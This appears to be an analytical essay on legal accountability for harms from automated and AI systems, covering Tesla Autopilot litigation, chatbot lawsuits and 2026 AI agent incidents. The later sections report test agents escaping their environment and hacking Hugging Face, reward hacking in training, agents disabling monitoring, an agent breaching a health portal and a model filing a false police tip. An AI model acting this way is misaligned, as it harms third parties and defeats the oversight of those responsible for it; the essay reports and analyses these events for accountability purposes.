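Both sides used the video to support their case. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the same data "amazingly helpful" because they showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking. The two arguments are compatible, and the jury apparently accepted part of each. In August 2025 it assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

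The jury set compensation at about $129 million and Tesla's share at roughly $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The division of fault fits the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. But Tesla, with a third of the fault, was ordered to pay about $243 million in total, while McGee's two-thirds of the compensation would have been about $86 million.

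It is less clear that the snapshot decided the verdict. The plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which criticizes the plaintiffs' arguments, lists three features they said the car lacked: software to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The snapshot matters most to the argument about braking. For the other two, the plaintiffs mainly needed to know where the car was, that Autopilot was on, and that McGee wasn't looking.

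Koopman and Nelson, speaking days after the verdict, also pointed to the design and to Tesla's marketing. They didn't suggest that the missing data had inflamed the jury. Tesla thought it had, and argued in its motion for a new trial (Tesla, 2025) that the court should never have let jurors hear the evidence about the data. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant impact. So the way the plaintiffs had to get the snapshot may have hurt Tesla more than what it contained.

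The case also differed from two earlier Autopilot trials, which Tesla won by arguing that drivers knew the risks and accepted responsibility. Benavides Leon and Angulo were not in the car and had accepted no such responsibility. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* had suggested that marketing a car as nearly autonomous might also make jurors more willing to blame its designers. Any of these factors could explain why Tesla lost this time, with or without better data.

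The main question on appeal is whether Tesla could have prevented the crash. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have saved the victims from such a reckless driver, who was pressing the accelerator. It adds that the missing features weren't standard and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause crashes by making cars stop unnecessarily. That objection has some force for the braking system but is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a car since 2017 that limited its hands-free system to mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

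In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed.

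The hacker doubts that anyone could repeat the discovery. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

### Conversations with chatbots

By late 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The cases were still pending. In many of them, the central evidence is the log of the user's conversations with the chatbot, which the two sides interpret very differently.

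Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no person or automated safeguard intervened.

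OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full transcripts supported a different account. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The parents use the log to criticise the product's design, while OpenAI uses it to point to the user's conduct.

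If the parents are right about the flags, the flags are the most important part of the record, because they would show that OpenAI's system had detected the danger and that the company could have programmed it to respond, for example by ending the conversation or alerting a person. The log doesn't show why OpenAI hadn't done so. As with Boeing, the evidence about the company's choices comes from its documents. The parents rely partly on OpenAI's published guidelines for the model, which they say changed in 2024 from having it refuse to discuss self-harm to having it stay in the conversation.

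Causation will be difficult to prove even with a complete record, because no transcript can show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Courts also have not settled how to treat a user's attempts to get around a safeguard. A careful designer should arguably expect a teenager in distress to say that a question is for a story.

People who weren't part of a chatbot conversation may not get to see it. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her and that OpenAI refused to hand over the full history of his chats. Some of the conversations were known only because he had posted them online. The estate therefore began with less access to evidence than the plaintiffs in Florida, who could retrieve the car's computer from the police.

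In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let her pursue claims that Character.AI's app was a defectively designed product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case ended without any decision about the logs.

### Winning without a trace

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt needed only a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had said. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as a page the chatbot linked to explained. Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund request and offered a C$200 coupon instead.

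In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

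Nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The answer contradicted the airline's policy, and the airline was the only company Moffatt had dealt with. Air Canada could also have prevented the error by testing the chatbot or removing it. Better tracing might have helped the airline complain to a software supplier, but an expert's report would have cost Moffatt many times the value of the claim.

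The law professor Anat Lior makes a more general version of this argument in Axios. Lior says that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data. Courts have long drawn such inferences about accidents that rarely happen unless someone was careless, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

The inference is strongest when only one party was in control. McGee's Tesla also ran a red light, but he was pressing the accelerator while Autopilot steered, so the violation alone couldn't show how to divide the fault. Chatbot cases are even harder because it isn't obvious what would count as a comparable violation in a conversation that lasts for months.

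Another law professor, Ryan Calo, tells Axios that American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In simple cases they could prove this by inference, as Lior proposes, but in most others they would need the company's records.

### Insurers' algorithms

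Patients who sue health insurers over automated denials often have only a denial letter as evidence when they start. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for care too early. The algorithm estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

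The plaintiffs put the algorithm's error rate at 90 per cent because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which are very weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials. UnitedHealth has data that could be used to make a better estimate.

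In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those based on the insurance contract. The insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The families therefore need to show that nH Predict effectively made them, but not how it works. Records of how often employees departed from its estimates might show this. The families allege that UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from the estimates.

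Records like these can change who looks responsible. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal documents from another insurer, Cigna, and reported that its doctors had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A single 1.2-second review would make one doctor look careless, much like the four seconds that Ana's loan officer spent on her file, but that average across 300,000 claims suggests that the company designed the process for reviews this short. Patients also sued Cigna, which says that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures.

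No court appears to have decided yet whether either insurer's system wrongly denied anyone's care. This is partly because records are missing and partly because the courts first had to decide which claims federal law allowed.

### Disputes that never reach a verdict

| Case | Key record and who held it | Held responsible before it emerged | Held responsible afterwards | Could that party have prevented the harm? |
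|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Sensor logs and cabin video, held by Uber | The driver, in much of the news coverage | The driver, in court | Yes, but so could Uber |
| Benavides | Collision snapshot, held by Tesla and in the car | McGee, who settled | Tesla as well, subject to appeal | Probably, by limiting where Autopilot worked |
| Moffatt | Screenshot, held by the customer | Nobody | Air Canada | Yes |
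| Raine | Chat log, held by the family and OpenAI | Nobody | Nobody yet | Disputed |
| UnitedHealth | Estimates and staff decisions, held by the insurer | Nobody | Nobody yet | Unclear without the records |

These cases are a poor sample of all disputes because companies can choose which ones to settle. Suppose a carmaker faces 20 lawsuits, and its logs weaken its defense in ten of them. If it settles those ten and wins the others at trial, the public will see ten verdicts in which the logs supported the carmaker's defense. Before the Florida verdict, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases.

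Tesla has continued to settle cases. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine and killed the driver, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had already ruled that the plaintiffs could pursue claims about misleading statements, including the name "Autopilot". In June Tesla had settled a separate case over a pedestrian's death.

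A company can pay a settlement without a verdict, but if the settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell how much it paid or whether the logs were the reason. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon say they turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla for "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what had happened. If they had accepted it, jurors would never have seen the snapshot.

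## Incident reports from 2026

Companies can often keep an incident secret if nobody outside has noticed it, so much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose systems caused them. In the best documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recorded thousands of the agents' actions but couldn't tell whose agents they were.

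### Whose agents were they?

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours it knew what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. It had first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

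OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity linked to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again.

The two companies then compared notes, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same outside storage account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The server name was a clue to the owner but not proof, since an intruder could have hijacked OpenAI's server to attack someone else. Settling the question required OpenAI's records.

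OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. But in a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general stressed that the company had identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and alerted the FBI.

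Both accounts are accurate. But if OpenAI's monitoring had missed the activity on 19 July, or if OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have a detailed log of the attack but nobody to hold responsible for it.

### From the models to the company

OpenAI's first statement was mostly about the models. The company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, described them as "hyperfocused" on passing the test, and acknowledged that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

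The report came out on 26 August, with a summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report described several earlier warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not understand the wider problem |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
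| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server | They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym test | They began stopping the tests and investigating |

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. In late May, some people seem to have had the knowledge and others the power to act, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. Knowledge and power were less separated on 27 June, because the responders knew that agents were acting beyond their task and the on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test.

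Stopping that one test might not have been enough, though. The intrusion at Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI started after the July repairs, so the clearest missed opportunity came on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing before the people in charge understood how serious the earlier problem was. OpenAI did not name any employee, which protects the on-call staff from becoming a moral crumple zone but also keeps outsiders from knowing who approved the restart.

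OpenAI also traced the behaviour back to training. In one exercise, it asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. Agents increasingly looked for such ways around their restrictions during one of the training runs that produced the unreleased model. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have contributed to what happened in July. That inference rests mainly on timing. Stage attribution, or retraining the model without those rewards, would be a better test.

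The evidence about how OpenAI set up the test is stronger. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The results were available before the incident, although OpenAI describes working out the figure during its investigation.

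OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get. The models' tendency to attack computers outside their task fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI presented this as reassurance about its products, but it is also the closest thing in the report to a but-for test, and it suggests that OpenAI's choice of test setup contributed to the behavior. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack, but it is less clear why it couldn't have told them to stay within bounds.

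### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two research organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI chose the dates for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation.

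The researchers could therefore check what the agents did, but not most of the facts that determine how far OpenAI was at fault, such as who saw the warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings.

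Even with both reports, the public doesn't have the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out this omission and notes that OpenAI did not respond to a question about it. The instructions matter for dividing responsibility because the training looks more like the cause if they told the agents to stay inside the test environment, and the test's design looks more like the cause if they didn't.

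### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, before its full report came out. They asked it to preserve 11 kinds of material, including anything about earlier incidents, concerns raised about safeguards, and the staff involved. They also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it had them under control, and that it not punish whistleblowers.

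Alabama then issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether the company broke consumer protection laws. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defines "OpenAI" to include its employees, officers and board members, which widens the search for documents but doesn't accuse any of those people.

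California opened an investigation in September and had served its own subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The same article mentions reports of a federal inquiry into several AI developers. Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, then served another subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

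On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company deceived the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. To win, California has to prove what OpenAI knew, what it promised and how it ran its tests, but not which training reward led to the intrusion.

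According to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. It is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty for one defendant would be $200,000, which would hardly deter a large company. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians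 and counted each person as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

By 5 December no court or regulator appeared to have penalised OpenAI over the intrusion, and neither company appeared to have announced compensation for Hugging Face. Most of the visible consequences for OpenAI were steps it chose to take. It stopped training the model that did most of the damage and locked away its weights. It also delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and said it would slow the pace of model development, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These delays put some of the burden on the party best able to prevent the intrusion, so accountability has started to shift, although OpenAI decided how long the delays would last.

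### A health portal and a police tip line

Other victims waited much longer to find out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn that OpenAI was involved until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

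In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes its models' unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

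The police site had marked the tip as spam, so officers had little reason to look for whoever sent it. Hugging Face, by contrast, was already looking for an intruder when OpenAI contacted it, and each company could check what the other had found. A victim who doesn't know about an incident, or doesn't think it matters, depends entirely on the developer to report it.

Long delays can happen because a company doesn't notice what its agent did, or because it notices and doesn't tell anyone. Better monitoring would help companies notice, but getting them to tell others calls for a legal duty to report by a deadline. In both cases the company could have limited its agent's access to real websites beforehand, as Anthropic did afterwards. Nobody appears to have been penalized for either incident.

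### The school in Minab

The worst of these cases has the least public evidence. Early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

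Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

Each explanation would make different people responsible. If the intelligence was out of date, the people who maintained it might have prevented the strike whether or not the military used AI. If someone ignored a warning, that person would be partly responsible. If the pace left too little time for checking, the commanders who set it would also share responsibility. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have been working at once, and the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

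Records of the intelligence, the system's recommendation and the approval could help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's position shows that a supplier may not have such records for its own model. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Amodei's point about the human decision makes an unnamed officer the easiest person to blame.

| Case | Publicly named | Penalty or payment so far | Disclosure | Could that party have prevented it? |
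|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Two models, then OpenAI, but no employee | None known, apart from OpenAI's own delays and repairs | First by the victim, then by OpenAI, followed by subpoenas | Yes |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI and its agent | None known | About three months later | Probably, by restricting the agent's access |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic and Claude Haiku 4.5 | None known | By Anthropic, about two months later | Yes, by restricting the model's access |
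| Minab school | The US military, with Palantir and Anthropic as suppliers | None known | Press reports, but no official findings by late November | Disputed |

### What companies choose to publish

Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to publish the instructions missing from its report. But attackers could learn from full traces how to repeat an intrusion, and the traces can contain private data and trade secrets. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property.

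Giving investigators the full traces and the public a redacted version would avoid some of these problems. METR has asked for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Investigators with that access could test whether OpenAI's training rewards mattered, but they would also need the company's internal messages to establish who could have stopped the tests.

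Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the duty starts only when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a commercial product, so the duty might cover its share of the intrusion but not the rest. A company can therefore test an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, when an accident may be most likely, without having to report what happens.

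For now, companies that publish more give their critics more evidence. California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that some of its agents had disabled monitoring. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI has some basis for objecting that it was singled out. If every developer had to report such incidents, candid companies would be at less of a disadvantage.

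California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, compared with the 80 or more in the complaint. METR's list, which covers several major developers, had 44 incidents. The definitions and dates may differ, but the public lists probably leave out many cases. A ranking of AI companies by published incidents would partly reflect how much each had chosen to disclose.
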